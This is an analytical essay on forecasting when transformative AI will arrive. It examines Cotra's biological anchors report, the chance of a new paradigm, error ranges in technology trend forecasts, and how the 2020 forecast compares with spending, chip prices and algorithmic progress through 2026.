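The limits deep learning has overcome were in code and mathematics, where a computer can score millions of attempts. The remaining limits involve the physical world or feedback that takes months. In July 2026 LeCun still called language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. That is too strong, since current models can answer questions about video, but he is right that nobody sells a car that drives itself everywhere or a robot that can run a household.

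Transformative AI may not require either of them at first. In her 2022 update, Cotra lowered the threshold to a model that can automate AI research. That work is largely programming and mathematics, which LeCun concedes language models can do. A language model that can't drive might still help researchers find a way to build AI that can. Byrnes expects language models to be useful research tools, as earlier software was, but not to make the discovery themselves. If he is wrong, a ceiling on present methods could delay transformative AI only slightly.

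### Continuing from where the old method stopped

In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, that language models will stop short of the goal. He still thinks extrapolating their progress is the best way to forecast. A new method might arrive soon enough to avoid a significant delay, and he puts the chance of one as important as the transformer at 25 percent within three years. He also argues that laboratories have little reason to pursue other methods while scaling still works. When it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which scaling will resume "from wherever it left off".

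He notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but that developers spent most of that time scaling up. Huge data centers would already be in place for the next method.

How much a stall in deep learning matters depends on what the next paradigm can do with the compute. The simplified medium-horizon calculation gives a date of 2044. The table shows the new date if progress stops in 2032, under three assumptions about the next paradigm.

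| Replacement found in | Resumes at the old level and pace | Uses all the compute added since 2032 | Needs hardly any compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 2044 | 2044 | 2032 |
| 2037 | 2049 | 2044 | 2037 |
| 2050 | 2062 | 2050 | 2050 |

Alexander's view is in the first row and first column, where the original forecast still holds. Byrnes's method belongs in the last column, where the compute forecast does not affect the date. If the replacement takes until 2050, the original date is wrong in every column.

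Alexander is probably right that chips will carry over, since most proposed replacements are also neural networks. Data may not carry over, because a developer that has spent years collecting text and programming tasks would need quite different data to train LeCun's world models. Existing proposals also don't guarantee a quick recovery. Researchers have worked on theories of the cortex for decades, and according to Byrnes, the simulations based on them are still toy models with no practical use.

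### Computing hardware as a precedent

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a more general argument for continuation in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Any one method improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits. The approaching limit gives people a reason to develop a successor, which begins to rise as the old method levels off. Together, these curves can form one long exponential trend, which a forecaster can extend without knowing what the next method will be.

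His main example was the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. By his count, it had risen since about 1900 through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1950 would have been right to expect enormous progress, even though nobody had yet made an integrated circuit.

The record is good evidence that a trend can outlast a method, but weaker evidence that its rate stays the same. William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) found a major break around the Second World War, with much faster progress afterwards. A forecaster who extrapolated from the progress of mechanical calculators would have been far too pessimistic about electronic computers.

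The most regular part of the record also involves the fewest changes of method. Genewein and colleagues give growth in compute per dollar of about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, or roughly 40 billion-fold in total. Nearly all of that growth came from integrated circuits, the last of Kurzweil's five technologies. Engineers made large changes along the way, such as putting more processors on each chip in the mid-2000s, when they could no longer raise the speed of a single processor much. But they did not replace the integrated circuit itself, so the trend of those sixty years was not tested by a change of that kind.

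Bloom and colleagues, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, estimated in 2020 that keeping chip progress on trend required about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research may need a similar increase. If AI systems become capable researchers, developers could achieve that increase much faster. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, they could run 18 times as many copies in about fifteen months. This helps only if present methods produce such systems before progress from those methods stalls.

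Computing is also a favourable example. The cruising speed of airliners, by contrast, rose quickly from propeller aircraft to jets but has barely changed since the 1960s. Supersonic flight was faster, but too expensive to replace subsonic flight. Reaching a limit gives people a reason to look for a new method, but an affordable one may not exist.

Progress in AI is harder to measure on a single scale than progress in hardware. Relays and chips both perform calculations, so one graph can show both. A world model trained on video has no text-prediction loss to compare with a language model's, and its advantage may lie in tasks at which language models score zero. The combined capability index from Ho and colleagues comes closer to a common measure, and it stayed near its trend when reasoning models arrived. But those were still language models, so the index has not yet been tested on a change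 as large as LeCun or Byrnes expects.

In computer hardware, the successor technologies were also further along than the proposed successors to current AI methods are now. Engineers had working transistors in 1947, while vacuum-tube computers were still improving, and could compare the two directly. LeCun has prototypes of his world models, but told the audience in June that they would not produce anything like human-level AI within a year. Nobody has a prototype of the algorithm that Byrnes describes.

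## Deciding how wide the range should be

Nobody can predict when an algorithm with no prototype will arrive, but a forecaster can widen the range to allow for one. A range like Epoch AI's doesn't do this, because it covers only mistakes about the inputs. Researchers have used dozens of technologies to measure how far trends drift from their past rates, but evidence on how often forecasters overlook the approach that turns out to matter is much harder to find.

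### How far a trend drifts

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible starting year, they used only the six years of costs up to that point to project the average rate of change forward, then compared the result with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

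Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a bad year is never made up. A forecast τ years ahead then goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks pile up, which adds variance in proportion to τ. The forecaster has also estimated the yearly rate from only m past changes, so the rate itself is slightly off, and that mistake grows with every year of the forecast. Its contribution to the variance is proportional to τ²/m. Together:

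Variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the size of a typical yearly shock. Since the forecaster has to estimate K too, the full formula multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is the same at every horizon. With ten years of data, the bracket is 7.5 for a forecast 5 years ahead and 120 for one 30 years ahead. The 30-year forecast therefore has 16 times the variance and, taking the square root, four times the typical error.

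| Years of data | Typical error at 5 years | At 10 years | At 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 K | 5.5 K | 14.5 K |
| 10 | 2.7 K | 4.5 K | 11.0 K |
| 20 | 2.5 K | 3.9 K | 8.7 K |
| 60 | 2.3 K | 3.4 K | 6.7 K |

In a 30-year forecast based on ten years of data, three-quarters of the variance comes from error in the estimated rate. A longer record reduces that error a lot, provided the true rate stayed constant throughout. Farmer and Lafond tried records of up to 16 years and found that forecast errors shrank about as the formula implies.

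The simple formula assumes that the shocks follow a bell curve and that each year's shock is independent of the next. The second assumption failed, since good years tended to follow good years, and the actual squared errors were about twice the predicted ones. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well over the whole 20 years. The correction makes every forecast less certain but hardly changes the comparison between horizons. With ten years of data, the error at 30 years is still about four times the error at 5.

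A forecast of solar panel prices shows how wide an honest range can be. Prices had been falling by about 10 percent a year, a trend supported by 33 years of data. At that rate, they would fall by more than four-fifths between 2013 and 2030. Farmer and Lafond still estimated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The price of compute is the closest match for a forecast of AI. In the simplified medium-horizon calculation, the price halves every two and a half years and a brain-sized model becomes affordable in 2044. Among the 53 technologies, faster improvement went with larger shocks, and the fitted line implies a yearly shock of about 23 percent for a price falling at this rate. If the forecaster in 2020 had only ten years of prices, and the correlation between years is included, one standard deviation of good luck brings the date forward to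 2040, and the same amount of bad luck delays it to the late 2050s. With sixty years of prices, roughly the length of the real record, the range is 2041 to 2051. Bad luck moves the date further than good luck because spending and methods have both reached their limits by the mid-2040s, leaving little to make up a shortfall.

Even the wider span is narrower than the one produced by varying horizon length, which moved the date from 2035 to 2067 in the same calculation. Noise in the hardware trend adds a fairly small error. The trend in methods is less certain. The main record for language models covers eleven years, so most of the error in a thirty-year projection would come from misestimating the rate, even if the true rate never changed.

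Adding a second variable hasn't narrowed these ranges much. Some forecasters prefer an experience curve, in which cost depends on how much of the product the world has made so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested such curves against a plain time trend and found them only slightly more accurate. When one method was badly wrong, the other usually was too, and in the same direction.

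The measured errors may be too small for AI. Farmer and Lafond picked their 53 technologies by looking at the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Even among the 53 they kept, progress at the longer horizons was slightly slower than forecast. However, they left years with sudden changes of trend in the data, so the measured errors already include the effects of ordinary changes in manufacturing method.

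Chips may also be a special case. Sarma and colleagues point out that the semiconductor industry built its planning around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace. Companies can't plan to discover a better training method by a certain year the way they can plan to build a factory.

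### Moravec's forecast

In 1988 Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI for about 2010. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his reasoning had much the same form as Cotra's. He started from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations researchers understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Then he extended a graph of computer speeds to see when the best supercomputers would match it.

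The hardware arrived on time, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky, who uses the case as a warning about Cotra's method, dates the hardware to 2008, though Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed that speed by 2002.

In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Moravec defends his 2010 date by saying that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift it by only seven years. That is correct if computers double in speed about once a year, and it would have given his 1988 forecast a range of roughly 2003 to 2017. That range would have allowed only for errors in the two numbers he had, the speed of the brain and the speed of computers. He had no estimate of the computation needed for training. At 10¹³ operations per second, training GPT-4, which is well short of what he had in mind, would take more than 60,000 years. Doing it in one year would require a computer 60,000 times faster, which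 would take about sixteen more years of growth at Moravec's rate.

More careful work on the retina would not have fixed this. A forecaster who wanted an honest range in 1988 would have had to allow a substantial probability that matching the brain's speed was not enough, without being able to say what else was needed.

### Always thirty years away

Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, says that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future. The usual explanation is that thirty years is close enough to interest readers and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. Cotra's 2020 median forecast of 2050 fits the law exactly, though other forecasts fit it less well.

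| Forecast | Made in | Central date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Cotra's report | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Cotra's update | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| Next survey of AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Kokotajlo | late 2025 | about 2030 | 5 |

These forecasts have different targets, since the surveys that Sarma and colleagues report asked when machines would outperform people at every task, while Cotra forecast an economic transformation. Still, if Platt's law held, every central date would move one year later each year. Since 2020, most have instead moved earlier, and quickly. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift from mid-century toward the 2030s in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. Kokotajlo's latest revision moved his date later, from about 2027 to about 2030, but that is still far less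 than thirty years away.

So the saying describes recent forecasts poorly. It may describe older ones better, and there is some evidence that those were not worth much. A 2015 study by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 predictions about AI, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". A new forecast can resemble the failed ones and still be right, but its author's expertise alone is not much reason to believe it.

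The recent agreement on earlier dates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters in this field read each other's work and often know each other, so they can all make the same mistake. The survey medians are unstable. The median date moved by 13 years between two surveys taken a year apart, and rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A forecaster who relies on such a survey should allow for an error of at least that size before considering anything about AI itself.

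### The record of other long forecasts

Studies outside AI disagree widely about how accurate 20- to 30-year forecasts are. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the year 2020 from works written in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed as a tested system, as a product for sale or in at least experimental use. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true.

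Kott and Perconti compare their result with three earlier studies. Albright examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente revisited 18 predictions about mental health care after 30 years. Fye and colleagues scored a large collection of technology forecasts by how close the predicted year was to the actual year.

| Study | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
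|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | The technology exists by the date | 76% |
| Albright | 33 | The forecast came true by 2000 | about 80% for computers and communication, under 50% for the rest |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | The event did or did not happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The year was right to within 30% of the horizon | 14% |

Most of the gap between the 76 and 14 percent accuracy rates probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast for 2020 as correct even if the weapon appeared in 2001. Fye counted a forecast of something 30 years away as correct only if it happened within nine years of the predicted date. A median date for transformative AI has to meet a standard closer to Fye's.

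Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technology scored higher than forecasts about physical systems (0.87 against 0.65). Albright had found the same difference and suggested that it arose because the steady fall in computing costs was already visible in 1967. This pattern supports the part of a scaling forecast that deals with chips and budgets, as does Moravec's experience.

Kott and Perconti's study doesn't answer the objection about paradigms, because it scored only technologies that somebody had predicted. An important weapon that the forecasters of the 1990s missed altogether had no effect on the score. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and say that failing to foresee a technology can do as much harm as predicting one that never comes. They also dropped statements too vague to judge and turned cautious ones into flat assertions,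 so that "It is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020". That made the statements easier to score but removed information about how sure the forecasters had been.

Anyone choosing the width of a range needs to know whether past long-range forecasts used ranges that were too narrow. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for this evidence for Open Philanthropy and found very little. Forecasters who looked ten or more years ahead had rarely attached probabilities to their claims. If half of a person's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they were 50 percent confident in each but a terrible one if they were 90 percent confident. Without the probabilities, nobody can tell which of these describes the forecaster.

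Muehlhauser also found that some forecasts were too vague to check. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, but a 1964 forecast that automation would produce "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 can't, because it doesn't define what such a machine would have to do. The studies also rarely compared the forecasters with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser paid Fye's team to do a follow-up study on long-range forecasts, and found that hard to learn from as well.

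One later study avoids several of these problems. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) went back to the probabilities experts had given in 1988 and 1997 that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or particular borders would change over the next 5, 10 or 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on weapons but not on borders.

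The forecasts were surprisingly accurate. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures accuracy as the chance that a forecaster rated a case where the event happened as more likely than a case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On the 25-year questions about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89.

This is good evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead isn't hopeless, but it doesn't help much in deciding how wide a range for AI should be. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, so the scores are probably due in part to easy questions. The score also measures only how well a forecaster ranks the cases. Someone can know that one country is much more likely than another to build a bomb and still set every probability twice as high as it should be. With transformative AI, there is no list of cases to rank, and the question is mostly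 when it will arrive.

### How soon a new paradigm might come

Old forecasts don't supply a figure for missed technologies, so a forecaster has to get one elsewhere. The simplest source is the time since the last big advance. Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something can be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose the last advance came a years ago and the next will come at some unknown time. Assume that today is a random moment in the gap between them, so that the share of the gap already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within t years if the whole gap is no longer than a + t, which means that the share already past is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is

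P = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 3/12, or 25 percent, chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Astral Codex Ten dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and the chance reaches 25 percent after a little over five. The tail is long, with a 23 percent chance that nothing comparable to the transformer appears in the next thirty years and a 10 percent chance that the wait exceeds 81 years.

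Scott Alexander regards these waits as upper limits because, although later discoveries may be harder to make, the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will soon add to it. He could be right, but the starting assumption is a larger problem. One month after the transformer appeared, the same formula would have given a 92 percent chance of another equally important advance within a year. The result also depends on which event counts as the last big advance. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the reasoning models of 2024, and counting from those makes the three-year chance 60 percent.

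Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors has a remedy for the early overconfidence. Davidson was estimating the date of AGI itself, without using any evidence about how close it looked. He treated each year since the field began in 1956 as an attempt that might have succeeded, and first asked how likely success had been in the very first year. In effect, this adds a constant b to the formula:

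P = t/(b + a + t)

If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, b is about 300. By 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(300 + 64 + 16), or about 4 percent. Lindy's rule, which sets b to zero, gives 20 percent from the same 64 years. Davidson's central estimate was about 8 percent rather than 4, largely because he also considered counting attempts by growth in research and computing instead of by calendar years.

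The constant represents how hard the problem seemed before anyone tried it. Researchers have already made advances on the scale of the transformer, so a value near 300 would be much too high for the next one. But even a value of 10 lowers Alexander's three-year figure from 25 percent to 14 percent. The past frequency of such advances gives a rough check. If they arrive at random about once every eleven years, the chance of one within three years is 24 percent. This is reassuringly close to Alexander's 25 percent, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both rest mainly on the transformer.

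### Adding a second route

A forecaster who accepts some chance of a new method can combine it with the trend. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster gives present methods a 40 percent chance of reaching the goal by 2036. Lindy's rule gives a 44 percent chance (7/16) that a new method as important as the transformer will appear by 2033. Suppose the forecaster also thinks that such a method, if it appears by then, has a 30 percent chance of being enough to reach the goal by 2036, after developers have had time to scale it up. The chance of reaching the goal through a new method is then 0.44 × 0.30, or about 13 percent.

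If the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.60 × 0.87, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48 percent. The new method adds eight percentage points to the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 30 percent estimate, for which there is no data. Changing it to 10 percent lowers the total to 43 percent, and changing it to 60 percent raises the total to 56 percent.

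So far the example assumes that present methods would eventually be enough. LeCun and Byrnes deny this, and a forecaster who takes them seriously should set aside some probability for a ceiling on what these methods can do. If that probability is 20 percent, the trend's chance by 2036 drops from 40 to 32 percent. The table also shows 2056, with an invented chance of 90 percent on the trend if there is no ceiling. By Lindy's rule, the chance that a new method appears by 2053 is 75 percent, and the chance that it is enough stays at 30 percent.

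| | By 2036 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend alone, no ceiling | 40% | 90% |
| Both routes, no ceiling | 48% | 92% |
| Trend alone, 20% chance of a ceiling | 32% | 72% |
| Both routes, 20% chance of a ceiling | 41% | 78% |

By 2036 the two corrections nearly cancel, leaving the forecast within a point of the original 40 percent. They no longer cancel by 2056, because without a ceiling the trend has almost certainly reached its target by then and the new method adds little. With a ceiling, the total falls by 14 points. Leaving out both forms of the objection may therefore do little harm to a ten-year forecast but a good deal to a thirty-year one.

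The total also assumes that the two routes are independent. More compute speeds up the trend and lets researchers test more new ideas, so the routes will tend to succeed or fail together. AI systems built with present methods could also discover the new one. If the new method worked only where the trend would have succeeded anyway, the total for 2036 without a ceiling would be 40 percent. But if laboratories look seriously for alternatives only when scaling stalls, as Alexander expects, the new method will tend to arrive when the trend has failed. If it arrived only then, the two probabilities would add up to 53 percent. The assumption therefore changes the 2036 total by at most eight points. For 2056, with a ceiling, the possible totals run from 72 to about 95 percent.

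Adding 8 points for the next advance on the scale of the transformer also counts such advances twice if the 40 percent came from a trend in effective compute that already includes the transformer. In that case, the second route should cover only changes larger than those already in the trend. Applying Lindy's rule to the age of deep learning instead gives a 30 percent chance of such a change by 2033, and the total for 2036 without a ceiling is then 45 percent.

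A ceiling also changes how a forecaster can state the range. In the example, present methods never reach the goal in 20 percent of cases, and in 70 percent of those the new method isn't enough either. That leaves a 14 percent chance that neither route ever succeeds. Further inventions would reduce this figure, but nobody knows how quickly. Until it falls below 10 percent, there is no year by which the goal is 90 percent likely, and a forecaster who ends the range in a definite year claims more than they believe. It is better to give the probability of success by each of several dates and, separately, the probability of "later or never". Cotra's results had this form, with almost 80 percent by 2100 and the rest left for later or never.

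## Checking the 2020 forecast against the years to 2026

It is too early to score Cotra's probabilities by date. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, with her best-guess inputs, the chance that a developer could afford to train a transformative model by 2030 was about 8 percent. The absence of such a model in October 2026 is therefore no evidence against her. But her figures for spending, chip prices and better methods in 2025 can now be compared with what happened.

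### Spending and prices in 2025

In 2020, when GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million, Cotra made the bold forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, shows a record still in the hundreds of millions. According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, the largest runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend in costs continues, which would make Cotra right about the scale of the build-up but about two years early.

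Cotra's 2020 forecast was too cautious about chip prices. It started from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed the price would halve every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of $490 million, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. In 2022, Cotra had raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, because newer chips were better, large companies paid less than the public rental price, and developers were getting more out of each chip. By this measure, the revised figure was too high.

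| | Cotra's forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $490 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| **FLOP in the largest run** | **4 × 10²⁶** | **5 × 10²⁶** |
| Yearly gain from better methods | about 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| **Effective compute, in FLOP with 2020 methods** | **1.5 × 10²⁷** | **1.2 × 10²⁹** |

The errors in cost and price nearly cancelled out, so the forecast of physical compute was almost exact. Effective compute was about 80 times higher than forecast, and nearly all of that difference came from methods improving more than forecast.

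### The error about better methods

Astral Codex Ten reaches the same diagnosis using yearly growth rates, which Scott Alexander takes from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model by John Crox. The forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data put it at 10.7-fold. Methods improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold, which explains about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Physical compute also grew somewhat faster than forecast, partly because neither Cotra nor Davidson had allowed for longer training runs. (Cotra still got the level for 2025 right because she assumed that the largest unpublished runs of 2020 were already several times bigger than the published ones.)

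Her main source for the rate was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, with some support from elsewhere. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Christiano read an older survey of six fields as suggesting a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She also thought such a model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. This adjustment accounts for about a third of the shortfall, and the rest was already in the 16-month figure.

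Alexander attributes that figure to the target, since matching AlexNet is much easier than pushing the frontier. This is probably only part of the explanation. Hernandez and Brown's halving time hardly changed when they used a harder target, and a later estimate put the halving time for ImageNet itself at nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. The original measurement may have understated progress even on its own task.

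Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and nostalgebraist pointed out that it rested on one paper about image classifiers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that methods would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price and efficiency trends. Using a distribution for each would have given more weight to early dates and shown how much the forecast depended on how fast methods improved.

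The threefold figure describes the compute needed to reach a given performance with language models, but Cotra forecast the compute needed to train a transformative model. Nobody has trained such a model, so nobody has measured how fast that requirement is falling.

### How far the correction moves the date

Alexander describes the forecast as crossing twelve orders of magnitude, from about 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 to about 10³⁵ FLOP, which Astral Codex Ten had earlier given as the report's median requirement. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that range in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in about 12. Counting from 2020, the faster rate would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in 2032 rather than 2042.

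The first of these dates is well before Cotra's median of 2050 because her growth rates fall over time. In her forecast, spending doubles every two years after 2025, and with her rates for prices and methods, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it takes 30 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. The measured rate could also fall. If spending stops growing after 2028, as Nesov expects, and methods keep improving threefold a year, the date moves from 2032 to 2034.

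Alexander says that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations. In Cotra's framework, this works only if the forecaster also removes her limit on the total gain from such progress. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress reaches the 1,000-fold limit in the medium-horizon example in a little over six years, so the simplified calculation still gives 2044, compared with 2033 without the limit.

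Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model changes the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date at which AI could do all economically valuable work from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute required 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², which on its own moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. His average was about 2030 after he allowed for slower growth in compute and considered more cautious and more aggressive cases.

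Crox lowered the compute requirement by estimating that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, then applying Davidson's assumption about how much more compute full automation takes. The requirement changes fairly little within the range he considers plausible, 1 to 10 percent, and rises only to 5 × 10³² FLOP at 1 percent. A figure outside that range, such as 0.25 or 15 percent, would shift the predictions substantially. About half of the move from 2040 to 2030 is therefore based on measured data, and the rest on a judgement about what the 2024 models could do.

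Effective compute reached 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2025, above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, but no transformative AI followed. This counts somewhat against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave only 5 percent of the weight. The short-horizon anchor's median of 10³¹ is about 80 times the 2025 figure, and developers would reach it around 2027 if effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year.

Alexander thinks the shortest horizon is already ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and the world has not been transformed. But Cotra's horizon length describes how much experience one training sample requires, and a model trained on short samples may learn to do long tasks, as the Dota program did. The short-horizon anchor puts transformative AI at about 10³¹ FLOP, but nobody has trained a model with that much effective compute. Alexander's claim that the choice of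 horizon matters less than it seemed is better supported. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, it takes about three years to cover a thousandfold difference in the requirement, compared with seven and a half years at 2.5-fold.

### What the superforecasters expected

Cotra's inputs look better beside those of the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who made their forecasts between June and October 2022.

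| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (2022 revision) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Required compute halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

At $35 million and 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the largest run of 2024 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with nearly that much in 2022. If spending doubled every 8.4 years from $35 million, the largest run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, less than Grok 4 cost in 2025. The slow growth in spending was also the biggest reason these inputs gave a later date. With these inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 and a 20 percent chance that the compute is affordable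 by 2050, compared with her 46 percent.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the comparison, quotes the forecasters' reasons. They said that training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that cheaper chips would offset the desire for larger models. Some took Hoffmann's results to show that there wasn't enough text to train much larger models, and expected GPT-4 to be hardly bigger than Chinchilla.

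These observations about 2022 were sensible, but the forecasters mostly took current costs and added a modest increase. Cotra asked how much a company would be willing to spend to get a transformative model, and worked back from that. Her approach did much better here, although ChatGPT's success at the end of 2022 helped bring in money that neither she nor the forecasters had specifically anticipated.

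Some of the error on prices came from the question, which asked for retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Forecasters also made plain mistakes. On one team, five of the eight relied on outdated figures.

The superforecasters did better than Cotra on methods, the input she got most wrong. Their halving time of 1.6 years was closer to the later estimates, though it was for image recognition and so isn't quite the same quantity. More generally, the superforecasters did about as well as the subject experts across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

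### Reasoning models as a change of method

None of these comparisons settles whether a new paradigm appeared. The obvious candidate is the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1. It writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Users can get more accurate answers by letting the model do more computation on each question.

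Progress on some measures then sped up. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and has each model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time people take, and uses the curve to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole record since 2019. These rates are equivalent to 17-fold and 3.6-fold growth a year.

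GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. If that had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached two and a half hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The model was therefore about 15 months ahead of the slower, 196-day trend.

The recent growth rate is uncertain. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model it tested in spring 2026 had already reached that level. The tasks are mostly programming and similar work with a clear score, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace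 a person for a day and a half of ordinary office work.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test and shows a smaller change. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, a gain of 16.5 points in 21 months. In the next 21 months it rose by about 25 points, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) also said that reasoning models were helping capabilities improve faster. However, the acceleration Ho and colleagues found in the index began some months before those models appeared. The index has no natural unit either, so a gain of ten points may not represent the same improvement at 130 as at 160, and it can't measure abilities that no benchmark tests.

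Astral Codex Ten calls the change a kink, meaning a bend in a trend that otherwise continues. Alexander finds only two in the history of AI. The first came around 2010, when training compute began to grow much faster, and Cotra's forecast already included that. He doesn't think the second, in 2024, was the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. It affected a quantity that Cotra wasn't forecasting, and he thinks it was probably too small to matter much across twelve orders of magnitude.

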